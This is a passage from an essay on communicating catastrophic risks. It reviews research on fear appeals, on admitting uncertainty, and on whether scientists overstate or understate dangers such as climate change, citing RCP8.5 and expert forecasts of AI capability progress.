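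People who design such messages may not notice the problem. In *Reactions to threatening health messages*, members of Kok's group described booklets from earlier experiments and asked people to predict their effects. The participants correctly predicted that the more threatening booklets would cause more anxiety, but they also expected those booklets to make readers feel more at risk, when in the original experiments readers had felt less at risk. So a campaigner can't conclude that she has persuaded her audience because it is alarmed.

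### How much the choice of message matters

A frightening leaflet can change people's minds because it frightens them or because it tells them something they didn't know. Tannenbaum and colleagues' meta-analysis averaged the two effects together, because some of its comparisons were with milder messages and others were with no message. O'Keefe and Hoeken wanted to know whether one way of writing a message persuades better than another, so they excluded the meta-analysis from *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (2021).

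They analysed 30 meta-analyses, which together covered 1,149 studies. Each looked at one choice that a writer has to make, such as whether to tell a story or whether to use a strong or a weak threat. The median effect, measured as a correlation r, was about 0.10. For strong against weak threats, the average over 48 comparisons was also 0.10, which corresponds to a d of about 0.2. At that size, somebody who got the strong threat would be closer to the recommended position than somebody who got the weak one about 56 per cent of the time.

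The effects also vary widely around the average, and O'Keefe and Hoeken used prediction intervals to describe this variation. A confidence interval is the range where the true average probably lies, while a prediction interval is the range where the result of the next study or campaign will probably fall. For strong threats the confidence interval ran from 0.02 to 0.18, so they work better on average than weaker ones, but the prediction interval ran from −0.40 to 0.55. If the effects follow a bell curve, the weaker threat would do better about one time in three.

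Campaigners may struggle to predict which audiences will respond well to fear. O'Keefe and Hoeken found that looking only at particular kinds of message or audience hardly made effects larger or more consistent. Of the 30 message design choices they reviewed, 28 had prediction intervals that included both gains and losses in persuasiveness.

One of the two exceptions was a sales technique, and the other was the amount of evidence. Messages with more evidence were more persuasive than messages with less, with an average r of 0.23 and a prediction interval from 0.04 to 0.40. The figures come from different sets of studies, so they don't prove that evidence persuades better than fear on any given subject. But evidence was more dependable, and a scientist can supply more of it and stay honest. Stressing that a response would work, or that the audience could manage it, also had about twice the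 average effect of a stronger threat, although those results varied widely too.

These figures measure differences between messages, and a small difference doesn't mean that neither message works. Two warnings about a dam might both persuade most of the town. The figures may be too high, because studies that find no difference are less likely to be published. Tannenbaum and colleagues looked for signs of this bias in their data and found none, but O'Keefe and Hoeken point out that it is hard to detect.

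### A frightening text in 63 countries

Most of this evidence comes from health campaigns. For climate change, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, ran a much larger test, with 59,440 people in 63 countries. They asked behavioural scientists to propose ways to encourage climate action and tested 11 of them. One was a "doom and gloom" text about the consequences of climate change. Another asked people to write a letter to a child who would read it in the future, and another presented climate change as closer to home. The control group read a passage of literature.

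The frightening text was the best of the 11 at making people willing to share information on social media. It raised willingness by 12.1 per cent compared with the control group, and even people who doubted climate change became more willing. The information was a fact about how much eating less meat and dairy would cut emissions, so the text did more than make people pass on frightening news.

On the other outcomes it did worse:

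- Belief in climate change: the best intervention, which reduced the psychological distance of the problem, raised belief by 2.3 per cent. The frightening text had no clear effect, whatever people believed beforehand.
- Support for climate policies: writing the letter did best, raising support by 2.6 per cent. None of the 11 lowered support on average, but the frightening text lowered it among people whose belief in climate change was low to moderate.
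- Tree planting: participants could do up to eight pages of a tedious number-checking task, and the researchers paid for a real tree for each page. People who had read the frightening text did fewer pages than the control group.

The tree-planting result looks like the helplessness that Witte's model predicts, and the researchers suggest that people may have felt that planting a few trees was futile against so large a problem. But the letter to the future and two other interventions that weren't designed to frighten anybody also reduced tree planting. These were among the longest tasks, and people who had already spent more time on the survey may have had less patience for checking numbers, which came last. When the researchers adjusted for time, five interventions increased tree planting, though the frightening text was not one of them.

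A later analysis, *Emotional reactions to climate change predict climate-friendly outcomes in 63 countries*, examined the 5,167 people who had read the frightening text and rated eight emotions before and after. Anger, anxiety, depression, fear and guilt rose, while hope and indifference fell. People who felt more of the negative emotions gave more climate-friendly answers on every outcome, including the online task. Indifference, rather than helplessness, was the main predictor of less climate-friendly answers. The analysis recommends that communicators focus on reducing indifference.

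This seems to contradict the tree-planting result, because the text increased the emotions that went with planting more trees, yet its readers planted fewer than the control group. The original experiment compared readers with people randomly assigned to read something else, so it shows what the text caused. The later analysis only compared readers with one another. Someone who already cares about the climate is likely both to be more upset by the text and to plant more trees, so the emotion may not be what makes her plant them. The original comparison is therefore the safer guide to what a campaigner would achieve.

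In a linked study, academics predicted the interventions' effects on beliefs and policy support in the United States better than the general public did, but neither group could accurately predict the effects on behaviour.

### From smoking and climate to extinction

Warnings about extinction are mostly meant to win support for a policy, and the health experiments provide little direct evidence about that. Of the 248 samples in the 2015 meta-analysis, 202 concerned health, where the person at risk is usually also the one who can act. The climate trial is closer, since it measured support for carbon taxes and similar policies. In that trial, fear made people talk more but did not reliably increase their support for action.

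The climate trial also had an unusual advantage, because its participants already believed strongly in climate change, averaging about 86 on a scale from 0 to 100. Policy support fell after the frightening text among those who had started with doubts. For an unfamiliar danger, such as nuclear winter in 1983, far more of the audience may start out doubtful. If they react as the climate doubters did, a frightening first announcement could put off the people a new warning most needs to persuade. They may react differently, because doubting a familiar and politically divisive claim is different from never having heard of it.

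Small effects can still matter in politics. If half of a country's voters support a treaty and a campaign shifts everybody's attitude by a d of 0.2, support would rise to about 58 per cent, enough to decide a close vote. But if only 5 per cent of people are ready to write to their representative, the same shift would raise the figure to about 7 per cent. These figures hold only if the shift lasts until polling day, and in roughly four-fifths of the samples in the 2015 meta-analysis, researchers measured the outcome on the same day as the message.

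These experiments also don't show what happens when the audience learns that a warning was exaggerated. A smoker who looks up the claims on a cigarette packet will find that they are true, but *Parade*'s readers could have learned a few years later that the models now predicted much milder cooling. An experiment that ends within the hour measures any benefit of a frightening message but misses most of the harm from overstating it.

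For the town below the glacier, the most useful change would be to add a sentence missing from all three versions: "If the siren sounds, take the path behind the school, which will get you above the water in ten minutes." This efficacy statement takes about seven seconds to say and, if the path is there, requires no exaggeration. A scientist warning of nuclear war has no comparable escape route to offer. She can truthfully tell people that a treaty might lower the danger and that governments have sometimes listened to voters, but this is much less reassuring.

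## Does admitting uncertainty weaken a warning?

Scientists often expect that admitting uncertainty will greatly weaken a warning, because listeners might not believe it or an editor might not print it. Psychologists have run dozens of experiments on whether caveats make a warning less believable, but few researchers have studied whether they make editors less likely to print it.

Doubt can take several forms, and people don't react to them all in the same way. The team's leader could describe hers on the radio in at least three ways:

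- A numerical range: "The chance of a flood in the next twenty years is about 5 per cent, but it could be anywhere from 0 to 15."
- A verbal hedge: "The lake might flood the town, though there is some uncertainty about this."
- Disagreement among experts: "Some of our modellers think the lake is dangerous, and others don't."

### Ranges and hedges

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments, with 4,249 people, that compared numerical ranges with verbal statements of uncertainty. In the first, 1,122 people read about unemployment in Britain, the number of tigers left in India or the rise in global temperature since 1880. Some saw a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third group read that there was "some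 uncertainty" and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

People in both caveat groups noticed the uncertainty, but only the hedge significantly lowered their trust. The pooled results of the four experiments, as differences (d) from people who saw no caveat, were:

| Caveat | Trust in the figure | Trust in its source |
|---|---|---|
| Range beside the figure | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| Verbal hedge | −0.55 | −0.21 |

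About 65 per cent of the time, a randomly chosen person who read the hedge would trust the figure less than a randomly chosen person who saw no caveat. For people who read the range instead, this falls to 54 per cent.

The effect depended on the wording. Adding only the word "estimated" didn't lower trust, but people didn't notice any uncertainty either, so a scientist who says "an estimated 5 per cent" has hardly admitted doubt. A range without a central figure lowered trust in the number, as did a plus-or-minus sign.

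van der Bles and colleagues also ran an experiment on the *BBC News* website in October 2019. Readers of an article about unemployment saw the rate as 3.9 per cent, as "an estimated 3.9%", or as an estimate "between 3.7% and 4.1%". The 1,531 who answered questions afterwards found the figure with the range less certain, but they trusted it, the statisticians and the journalist as much as the other groups did. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, obtained a similar result with COVID-19 statistics and 10,519 people. The range may have slightly lowered trust in the number, but it had no effect on trust in the source.

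Giving a range may do little harm partly because people pay little attention to its width. When the researchers doubled or halved the range for unemployment, people judged the figure about equally uncertain. The range on the BBC website was also very narrow. The glacier team's range reaches three times its best estimate, and a town might not accept it as calmly. The experiments also concerned present or past facts, which someone could in principle check, whereas a warning concerns the future.

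The reaction to the hedge is partly reasonable, because somebody who hears that a figure could be "somewhat higher or lower" can't tell whether it is off by 1 per cent or by 30. A more specific admission can do better. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes an experiment in which college students read news articles about cancer research. When the scientist who had done the study pointed out its limitations, students rated both the scientist and the journalist as more trustworthy, and didn't rate the scientist as less expert. This supports Steve LaBonne's practice of volunteering the weak points of his own evidence in court.

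### How likely is "very unlikely"?

Scientists can also put a probability into words. The IPCC gives such words fixed meanings in its reports. "Very likely" means a probability of at least 90 per cent, "likely" at least 66, "unlikely" at most 33 and "very unlikely" at most 10.

In a 2014 study, the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues tested how the public understands the IPCC's terms for probability, using 25 samples of people from 24 countries, in 17 languages. Readers took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended. When the researchers printed the numerical range beside each term, readers' interpretations came closer to the official meanings, and they distinguished better between the terms. The pattern was much the same in every country.

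The misreading weakens some warnings and strengthens others. If the IPCC says that heatwaves will "very likely" become more common, many readers will think the scientists are less sure than they are. But the glacier team's 5 per cent would count as "very unlikely", and a reader who takes that phrase to mean something closer to even odds might imagine 15 or 20 per cent. "Very unlikely" also suggests that people can ignore the lake. Writing "very unlikely, meaning less than one chance in ten" avoids both problems and takes only a few more seconds.

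### Best case, worst case and storm surge

In *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions*, Howe, MacInnis and colleagues (2019) had a representative sample of 1,174 Americans read scientists' predictions of how far global warming would raise sea level. Some read only the most likely figure, some also read a worst case, and some read both a best and a worst case, for example "as little as 1 foot, or as much as 4 feet".

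People who read the best and worst cases along with the most likely figure trusted the scientists more, and accepted the message more, than those who read only the most likely figure. Adding only the worst case did not increase trust or acceptance. On this evidence, campaigners who mention only the frightening end of the range make their warning less accurate without making it more believable.

Half of the respondents then read another caveat, which Stanford News (2019) quotes: "Storm surge could make the impacts of sea level rise worse in unpredictable ways." This sentence erased the gain from giving both extremes. The researchers write in their summary that trust declines when scientists admit the full extent of the uncertainty, but it fell only to about where it stood with the single estimate.

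According to the storm-surge sentence, things might be worse than predicted. A listener who thought in the precautionary way Russill describes would have taken this as a further reason to worry, but these respondents seem to have taken it as a reason to doubt the scientists. *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?* advises scientists to weigh the pros and cons of disclosing different forms of uncertainty.

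That advice is awkward for anyone warning of an unprecedented catastrophe. Sagan admitted this sort of doubt in *Parade*, since his group might have missed a factor and nobody could say how much it would matter. Scientists who disclosed only the doubts they could put limits on would seem more certain about nuclear winter than about a routine forecast, such as next month's unemployment figures. They have little excuse for doing so, because in the experiment the full set of caveats did roughly as well as none.

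### When experts disagree

In *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, Gustafson and Rice (2020) looked at 68 experiments with almost 39,000 participants. They sorted caveats into four kinds: numerical error, gaps in knowledge, disagreement among experts or evidence, and the possibility that later research will overturn any finding. Stating numerical error had positive effects or none, and admitting gaps in knowledge had mixed effects. Too few studies tested the caveat about later research to draw firm conclusions.

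Most of the harm came from reporting disagreement among experts. Negative effects appeared in 17 of the publications that tested it, and Gustafson and Rice counted none in which it helped. They suggest that disagreement is the only kind of caveat that gives people direct evidence against the claim, because it implies that some experts reject it.

But "harm" here includes some correct reactions. In several of these publications, the only clear change was that people thought scientists were less certain or less united. If scientists really are divided, an honest report should have that effect. The effect is harmful when the disagreement is false or exaggerated, as in stories that present scientists as divided over whether vaccines cause autism.

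One study in the review suggests that overstating expert agreement, besides being dishonest, can fail to persuade. Researchers told people that different proportions of experts, such as 60, 80 or 98 per cent, agreed about an environmental policy. Higher agreement raised support among people who trusted scientists but lowered it among those who didn't, perhaps because they suspected collusion when agreement was nearly unanimous.

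In an earlier experiment, *The effects of uncertainty frames in three science communication topics*, Gustafson and Rice (2019) gave 2,247 Americans stories about climate change, labels on genetically modified food, or dangerous machinery. Most of the caveats had no significant effect. Caveats about disagreement had some negative effect, but only in the climate stories. This difference is a reason for caution when warning of a new danger, because nobody knows in advance whether the public will treat it like climate change or like machinery.

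*A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) combined 71 studies with 62,895 people. Admitting gaps in knowledge slightly raised credibility (d = 0.09). Reporting scientific disagreement slightly lowered agreement with the message (d = −0.12), as did reporting technical uncertainty, mainly ranges and error (d = −0.15). None of the three significantly changed what people intended to do.

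The result for technical uncertainty seems to contradict the 2020 review, but it rests on only three studies, and the two teams classified caveats differently. Gustafson and Rice treated "it could be somewhat higher or lower" as a gap in knowledge, while Guo and colleagues gave almost the same words as an example of technical uncertainty. Guo's average for technical uncertainty may therefore include verbal hedges like those that did badly in van der Bles's experiments.

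The glacier team would do better to give its disagreement as numbers. "Our models disagree" and "the chance is between 0 and 15 per cent" rest on the same five results, but the second gives the town more information because it shows how large the disagreement is. It probably also loses fewer listeners. If somebody asked, the leader would still need to say that the range comes from different models, since otherwise she would be using the numbers to hide the disagreement.

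### Caveats and prior beliefs

Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, pooled 28 studies and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source. Twenty-three of the studies found no effect, and the result held in the seven studies without major flaws. This is good evidence that one admission of doubt doesn't ruin a scientist's reputation. It doesn't show that people believed the message as much when it included uncertainty, because a listener can trust the scientist and still take her figure less seriously.

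The experiments have other weaknesses. Most used invented communicators, and 18 of the 28 control texts already contained words such as "about" or "maybe", according to *How to reliably report uncertain data* (2026), an account of the study in the trade magazine Reporterzy.info. Those experiments therefore compared more doubt with less, which could hide a real effect. Almost all the experiments also measured trust immediately after people had read one text, so they can't show how a town would feel about a team that had expressed doubt every year for a decade.

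An average effect of zero can also result from opposite reactions that cancel out. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, found that a caveat lowered trust when the evidence fit what people already believed, and lowered it less or even raised it when the evidence didn't. This pattern held for both topics they studied and among people with opposing beliefs.

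So people who already fear climate change may trust a scientist less if she adds a doubt to bad news, while people who have dismissed the danger may trust her more. Some older experiments in Gustafson and Rice's review fit this pattern, including one on climate change in which giving numerical uncertainty had stronger effects among Republicans than among Democrats. Tim Palmer's experience with undecided people fits it too. But van der Bles's team found that people's attitudes to immigration did not affect how they reacted to caveats about migration statistics, so the pattern may not hold for every subject.

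A campaigner might therefore think caveats hurt her cause because she mostly hears from her own supporters. They are the most likely to be annoyed by her doubts and the least in need of persuading.

### Do editors and readers pass caveats on?

In most of these experiments, researchers gave people a text to read. The BBC experiment was more natural, but it counted only readers who had opened the article and agreed to answer questions. Such studies can show whether a caveat lowers belief, but not whether a story with caveats reaches fewer people, which was Schneider's main worry about television.

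Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion*, analysed over two million Twitter messages about research findings. They used a language model to score how uncertain each message sounded and counted its shares. Among messages by the same person, one that was a standard deviation more uncertain got about 4 per cent fewer shares, while one with a standard deviation more negative emotional words got 0.3 per cent more. On Twitter, at least, sounding sure seems to have helped scientific claims spread more than sounding alarmed did.

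Since hedged messages might differ from confident ones in other ways, the team also ran an experiment in which 292 people read ten messages, each in a confident or a hedged version, and said whether they would share them. People were less willing to share the hedged versions (d = 0.22) and trusted them less (d = 0.39).

The confident versions, however, did much more than leave out a caveat. In one, a study "unequivocally demonstrates" that a probiotic "significantly enhances" the absorption of amino acids. In the hedged version, it "suggests" that the probiotic "might potentially" do so. A scientist who states a plain finding with a range would avoid both the overclaim and the excessive hedging, so the experiment probably exaggerates what she would lose by admitting uncertainty.

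Journalists do remove caveats. *Against conventional wisdom* calls this streamlining, in which researchers, press officers and reporters each cut a message to fit and systematically lose its uncertainty. But reporters may do this for reasons other than finding doubt boring. *How journalists deal with scientific uncertainty* (2018) reports that Lehmkuhl and Peters examined about 25 cases of German reporting on neuroscience. In several, the journalists had too little experience of covering science to realize that the claims might be uncertain. Others lacked the standing in their newsroom to look into the doubts.

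If so, scientists can respond by putting the caveat in the press release. In 2016 Petroc Sumner and colleagues compared about a thousand press releases on health research with the resulting news stories. When a release contained caveats, the stories were much more likely to contain them too, and newspapers were no less likely to cover the research. These were ordinary medical findings, and newsrooms may treat a warning about the end of civilisation differently. Still, this is the most direct evidence on Schneider's fear, and it goes against it.

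A range also takes less time to say on air than most other caveats. "Somewhere between 0 and 15 per cent" takes about three seconds, so a scientist with a twenty-second spot still has seventeen seconds to talk about the lake.

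## Do scientists overstate or understate catastrophic risks?

Giving a range on air helps listeners only if the range is about right. The glacier team could honestly estimate a 5 per cent chance of a flood when the true figure is 20 per cent, or 0.1 per cent. A campaigner who stresses the worse end of a range may be correcting experts' errors if their estimates tend to be too low, and adding to them if they tend to be too high. Most of the evidence on whether experts' estimates are too low or too high comes from climate science, because climate scientists have published numerical forecasts since the late 1980s and some are now old enough to check.

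### Hansen and the ice sheets

Hansen (2007), in *Scientific reticence and sea level rise*, used the term "scientific reticence" for the gap between glaciologists' private concern and their public statements. James Hansen, then at NASA, had said that sea level was likely to rise by more than a metre this century if greenhouse gas emissions kept growing. When carmakers sued California's air regulator, their lawyer challenged him to name one glaciologist who publicly agreed. He couldn't, although he had sensed from conversations and emails that many of them were deeply worried.

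Hansen thought scientists were cautious partly because caution helped their careers. In 1978 John Mercer warned that global warming could break up the West Antarctic ice sheet and raise sea level by several metres. Hansen noticed that people saw the scientists who called Mercer alarmist as more authoritative, and he believed that cautious researchers found it easier to get funding. The Department of Energy had reversed a decision to fund his own group after he published a paper in 1981 on the likely effects of burning fossil fuels. He also wrote that journals accept papers more readily if they are "larded with caveats".

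Hansen objected mainly to the IPCC's 2007 projection of sea-level rise, which Keohane and his co-authors also criticised as incomplete. The panel gave a range of 18 to 59 cm by the end of the century and noted that it couldn't evaluate rapid changes in ice flow, but newspapers reported that the forecast had fallen. As an illustration, Hansen supposed that the ice sheets would add 1 cm in the decade to 2015 and that their contribution would then double every decade, which would raise the sea by about 5 metres this century. He admitted that he couldn't prove the ten-year doubling time. If the contribution doubled every twenty years instead, the same calculation would give about half a metre.

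He also admitted that he could not prove that scientists were reticent. His best evidence was a journalist's report of a scientific meeting in the late 1980s, soon after he had told Congress that greenhouse warming had begun. Participants said that most of them would agree in a secret ballot that the warming was probably there, but they were bothered that a colleague was telling Congress things they were "reluctant to say" themselves. This is direct evidence of a gap between what scientists believed and what they would say publicly, though only at one meeting.

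Hansen and his colleagues returned to the ice sheets in *Climate Sensitivity, Sea Level, and Atmospheric CO2* (2012), using evidence from the distant past. They found that sea level had risen and fallen by at least 20 to 40 metres, much more than ice-sheet models could reproduce, and concluded that real ice responds to warming more readily than it does in the models. Other scientists can check this argument, unlike Hansen's impressions of his colleagues. But even if the models are wrong, that doesn't show that anybody was keeping quiet.

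### Erring on the side of least drama

In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues looked for a pattern in published forecasts by collecting earlier studies, including one by Roger Pielke Jr., that had compared the IPCC's projections with what happened.

| What was forecast | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Sea level, 2001 report: a rise of under 2 mm a year | 3.3 mm a year from 1993 to 2006 | Too low |
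| Temperature, 2001 report | 0.33 °C of warming in 16 years, in the upper part of the range | Roughly right |
| Arctic summer sea ice, models in the 2007 report | Less ice in 2007 than in the worst case | Too low |
| Carbon dioxide emissions, scenarios from 1999 | Close to the highest scenarios until the financial crisis | Too low |
| Temperature and sea level, 1990 report | Smaller rises than forecast | Too high |

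The panel's projections also left out the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost could release, although permafrost holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere. Except in the first report, most of the errors were in the less alarming direction. Brysse and colleagues called this "erring on the side of least drama".

They proposed that the cause is that scientists value restraint and calm. A result such as the sudden collapse of an ice sheet provokes emotion, so scientists ask for more evidence before accepting it than they would for a dull result. A researcher who overdramatises also risks her reputation among her peers. Hostile newspapers and lobbyists attack over-prediction far more than under-prediction, which adds to the pressure to understate.

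They argued that the habit doesn't depend on politics, citing the dispute over whether a giant meteorite killed the dinosaurs. No industry had anything to lose, but many geologists resisted the idea, and the palaeontologist Dale Russell said his colleagues preferred whichever explanation caused the "minimum astonishment".

Their account of the ozone layer illustrates the outside pressure. In February 1992 NASA scientists announced that an ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring, because they had measured high levels of a chlorine compound that destroys ozone. The late winter was warmer than expected, so the icy clouds on which the ozone-destroying reactions take place did not form, and no hole opened. The *Washington Times* accused NASA of crying wolf. A spokesman then said that the agency would put out no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". A hole did open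 after a very cold winter in 2010–11. The episode shows how one false alarm can make an institution more cautious afterwards, although the warning itself was too dramatic to count as understatement.

The 2007 sea-level projection supports the theory more directly. The panel could have used the existing ice-sheet models with a warning attached, presented several rough estimates, or labelled its range as a probable lower bound. Instead it assumed that the flow of the ice would stay much the same. Soon afterwards, individual scientists published estimates as high as two metres. This led Brysse and colleagues to suspect that the bias is stronger in committees, which have to agree on a text, than in scientists working alone. Several of the panel's authors told them that the decision had been the best possible with the information available.

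A 2019 post on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate argued instead that the examples show a preference for things scientists can calculate over things they can only describe. On this view, the panel omitted rapid ice loss because nobody could put a reliable number on it. Effects that were reassuring but hard to calculate could help tell the explanations apart. If committees leave those out too, RealClimate's explanation is the better one, whereas the least-drama theory implies that they would include more of them. Brysse and colleagues discuss only omissions of alarming effects, so their evidence doesn't settle the question.

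### A worst case called business as usual

Critics who think climate scientists overstate the danger have a strong example in a scenario called RCP8.5. Climate modellers cannot predict how much carbon dioxide people will emit, so they run their models on a shared set of possible futures. RCP8.5, published in 2011, had the highest emissions of its set. In this scenario, emissions triple by 2100, coal use rises fivefold, and the planet warms by nearly 5 °C.

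The designers of RCP8.5 meant it as a bad case. *On the death of RCP8.5* (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026) puts it at about the 90th percentile of the available scenarios without climate policy, so roughly nine in ten had lower emissions. But many people presented it as "business as usual", the future to expect if governments did nothing. Hausfather and his co-authors partly blame poor communication between the energy modellers who wrote the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them. As in the dam example, this was worst-case selection, though many of those who did it may not have realised.

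In 2017 Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal to follow RCP8.5 at all. Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions*, asked their colleagues to stop treating the worst case as the likeliest outcome. They got several replies:

- *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020) reported that the scenario matched past total emissions to within 1 per cent, and was the best fit to mid-century under current and stated policies.
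- Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, complained that Ted Nordhaus, founder of the Breakthrough Institute, had relied heavily on an earlier piece by Hausfather in a *Wall Street Journal* opinion article that dismissed the need for rapid cuts in emissions.
- Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was happy to drop the phrase "business as usual" but thought the change "just not very substantive".

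The match with past emissions is weaker support than it sounds, because the scenarios differ little in their early years and diverge later. Among the newer scenarios that replaced RCP8.5 and the other RCPs, two mid-range ones fit near-term emissions much better than the highest one does. Mann's complaint is about how people used the argument, so it doesn't make the argument less accurate. As for Schmidt's remark, the label matters a good deal to a reader who takes it to mean that the world is heading for 5 °C.

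Experts still disagree about how early scientists should have noticed that RCP8.5 was implausible. The energy analyst Liebreich, in *RCP 8.5 is officially bollox*, argues that nobody familiar with its assumptions could in good faith have called the scenario plausible after 2006, when China set an energy efficiency target. Hausfather and his co-authors are more forgiving, because when RCP8.5 came out, emissions had risen by 30 per cent in a decade and clean energy was expensive, so a century of growing fossil fuel use didn't seem far-fetched.

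### The scenarios of 2026

In April 2026, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, set out the scenarios that climate modellers will use for the IPCC's next assessment. They left out emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, judging that these "have become implausible" because renewable energy is cheaper, governments have adopted climate policies and emissions have grown more slowly. They also said that plausibility is a subjective judgement and that the real future might fall outside their range.

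The final emissions figures for the new scenarios came out on 1 September. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, ran the old and new scenarios through the same simple climate model. The highest old scenario, SSP5-8.5, gives 4.7 °C of warming by 2100. The highest new scenario, in which governments roll back their climate policies, gives 3.3 °C, with a range of 2.6 to 4.4 °C. A scenario that keeps today's policies unchanged gives 2.9 °C.

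The old worst case was therefore about 1.7 °C above the path the world now seems to be on. Hausfather estimates that only about 0.7 °C of that gap is real progress and that the rest is warming that was never likely. He gets this by comparing today's path with the average of the old scenarios without climate policy, which projected about 3.5 °C of warming. He and his co-authors concede that nobody can know what would have happened without the policies. If the estimate is roughly right, though, speakers who presented RCP8.5 as the expected future overstated the warming by about a degree.

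President Trump announced that the UN's climate committee had admitted that its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!", and Pielke's *The Retreat Continues* (2026) points out that the new top scenario has less than half the carbon dioxide of RCP8.5. But the danger has not fallen as much as the emissions. The World Climate Research Programme's *cmip7 scenarios explainer* warns that warming could still pass 4 °C by 2100, because the climate may be more sensitive than the central estimate. The IPCC has also raised its assessment of the risks at any given level of warming. Scientists may therefore have overstated future warming but understated the harm each degree would do.

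### Journals, press offices and newsrooms

Journals and funders can reward drama as well as the caution Hansen described. A scientist studying crop failures gets a clearer result from a model with 5 °C of warming than from one with 2 °C, because the effect stands out better from ordinary good and bad years. Clear results are easier to publish. This is harmless as long as the paper labels the scenario as a worst case, but a press officer or reporter shortening the story can easily cut that label.

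News reports sometimes understate risks. In 2007, reporters who wrote that the sea-level forecast had been lowered left out the warning about ice flow, which made the news more reassuring than the evidence. Omitting a caveat simplifies a story, but whether it makes the story more alarming depends on the caveat.

*Media Coverage (or not) of RCP8.5 RIP* surveys how the press covered the retirement of the climate scenario RCP8.5. Pielke, who wrote it, has long criticized the scenario's use, but his examples include a balanced article in the *Berliner Zeitung*. The article argued that extreme scenarios had played too large a part in public debate for too long, but that this did not make climate research fundamentally wrong.

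### How to measure the bias

The most obvious method is to compare forecasts with outcomes. An unbiased forecaster should miss on the high side about as often as on the low side, so five independent forecasts would all prove too low by chance only one time in 32. But climate forecasts aren't independent. Brysse and colleagues mention that the oceans took up 50 per cent more heat than expected between 1963 and 2003. Water expands as it warms, which helps explain why the sea also rose faster than expected. If five forecasts depend on only two independent errors, all five would prove too low by chance one time in four.

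The result also depends on who chooses the forecasts and when they check them. Brysse and colleagues acknowledged that they had examined only a small share of scientists' projections. They counted projections of carbon dioxide emissions as underestimates because actual emissions were running close to the highest scenarios of 1999. The top scenario of that generation led to 4.6 °C of warming by 2100, over a degree more than scenario designers now find plausible. Repeating the comparison over a hundred years instead of ten therefore looks likely to show overstatement.

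There may be no outcomes to check warnings about the worst dangers against. Scientists can compare Sagan's claims about nuclear winter only with later models, which generally predicted milder cooling. The climate forecasts that can already be checked are about gradual changes over a decade or two, and an expert could be good at those and still badly wrong about the chance that an ice sheet collapses.

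Researchers can check for overstatement or understatement without waiting for outcomes by comparing an assessment with the papers behind it. A gap may mean that the committee softened the message, but it can have other causes. The IPCC's 2007 report projected up to 59 cm of sea level rise, while some papers estimated up to two metres. Those papers missed the report's deadline, although its authors had seen some of the methods and findings. Committees are also supposed to give weak papers less weight, so a gap can reflect good judgement. And if the papers themselves are too cautious, as Hansen believed, a committee that summarised them faithfully would repeat their error.

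Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told Brysse in an interview that scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios were worse than what the IPCC published. He was recalling other people's private opinions, so his account is only suggestive evidence.

The easiest method is to compare press releases with papers, because both texts exist and two readers can mark the differences independently, though this measures only what the press office added or removed. NASA's 1992 ozone warning might well have passed this test because the measurements behind it were sound, but the ozone hole it warned of never appeared.

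Such comparisons also depend on who makes them. In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey that asked, among other things, when AI would forecast as well as the best humans. Good Judgment complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the institute's blog post gave a very different account from its full report. Good Judgment may be right, but it sells the work of human forecasters and so has a financial interest in how the results are read.

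### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasts about AI can be tested sooner, because some can be checked within months. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting events. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14 per cent of a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed.

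A reader commented under the post that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five when the experts expected about two. That is a small sample, but other results also suggest that experts underestimated AI progress. In spring 2026 the institute asked about a measure from METR, a research group that tracks how long human experts take to do the software tasks an AI can complete. The median expert predicted that by the end of the year the best system would have an 80 per cent success rate on tasks that take human experts 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

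The institute found the same error when it checked 38 questions from its 2022 forecasting tournament. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants underestimated progress on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and that superforecasters underestimated it most.

Not every group of forecasters made this mistake. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast in a survey for 2025 was about right on benchmarks and too low on companies' revenue. People who volunteer for such a survey may follow the subject more closely than the average expert. Researchers also tend to ask about benchmarks on which they expect progress, and these may not be typical of everything AI might learn to do.

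All these forecasts are about capability, not danger. A system that solves five programming problems when two were expected has beaten the forecast, but its score can't be used to work out the chance of a disaster. Faster progress could leave less time for precautions, which is a reason to take warnings seriously. Showing that experts also underestimate the danger would still require evidence about what capable systems do and how well people can control them.

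### Cautious committees and dramatic headlines

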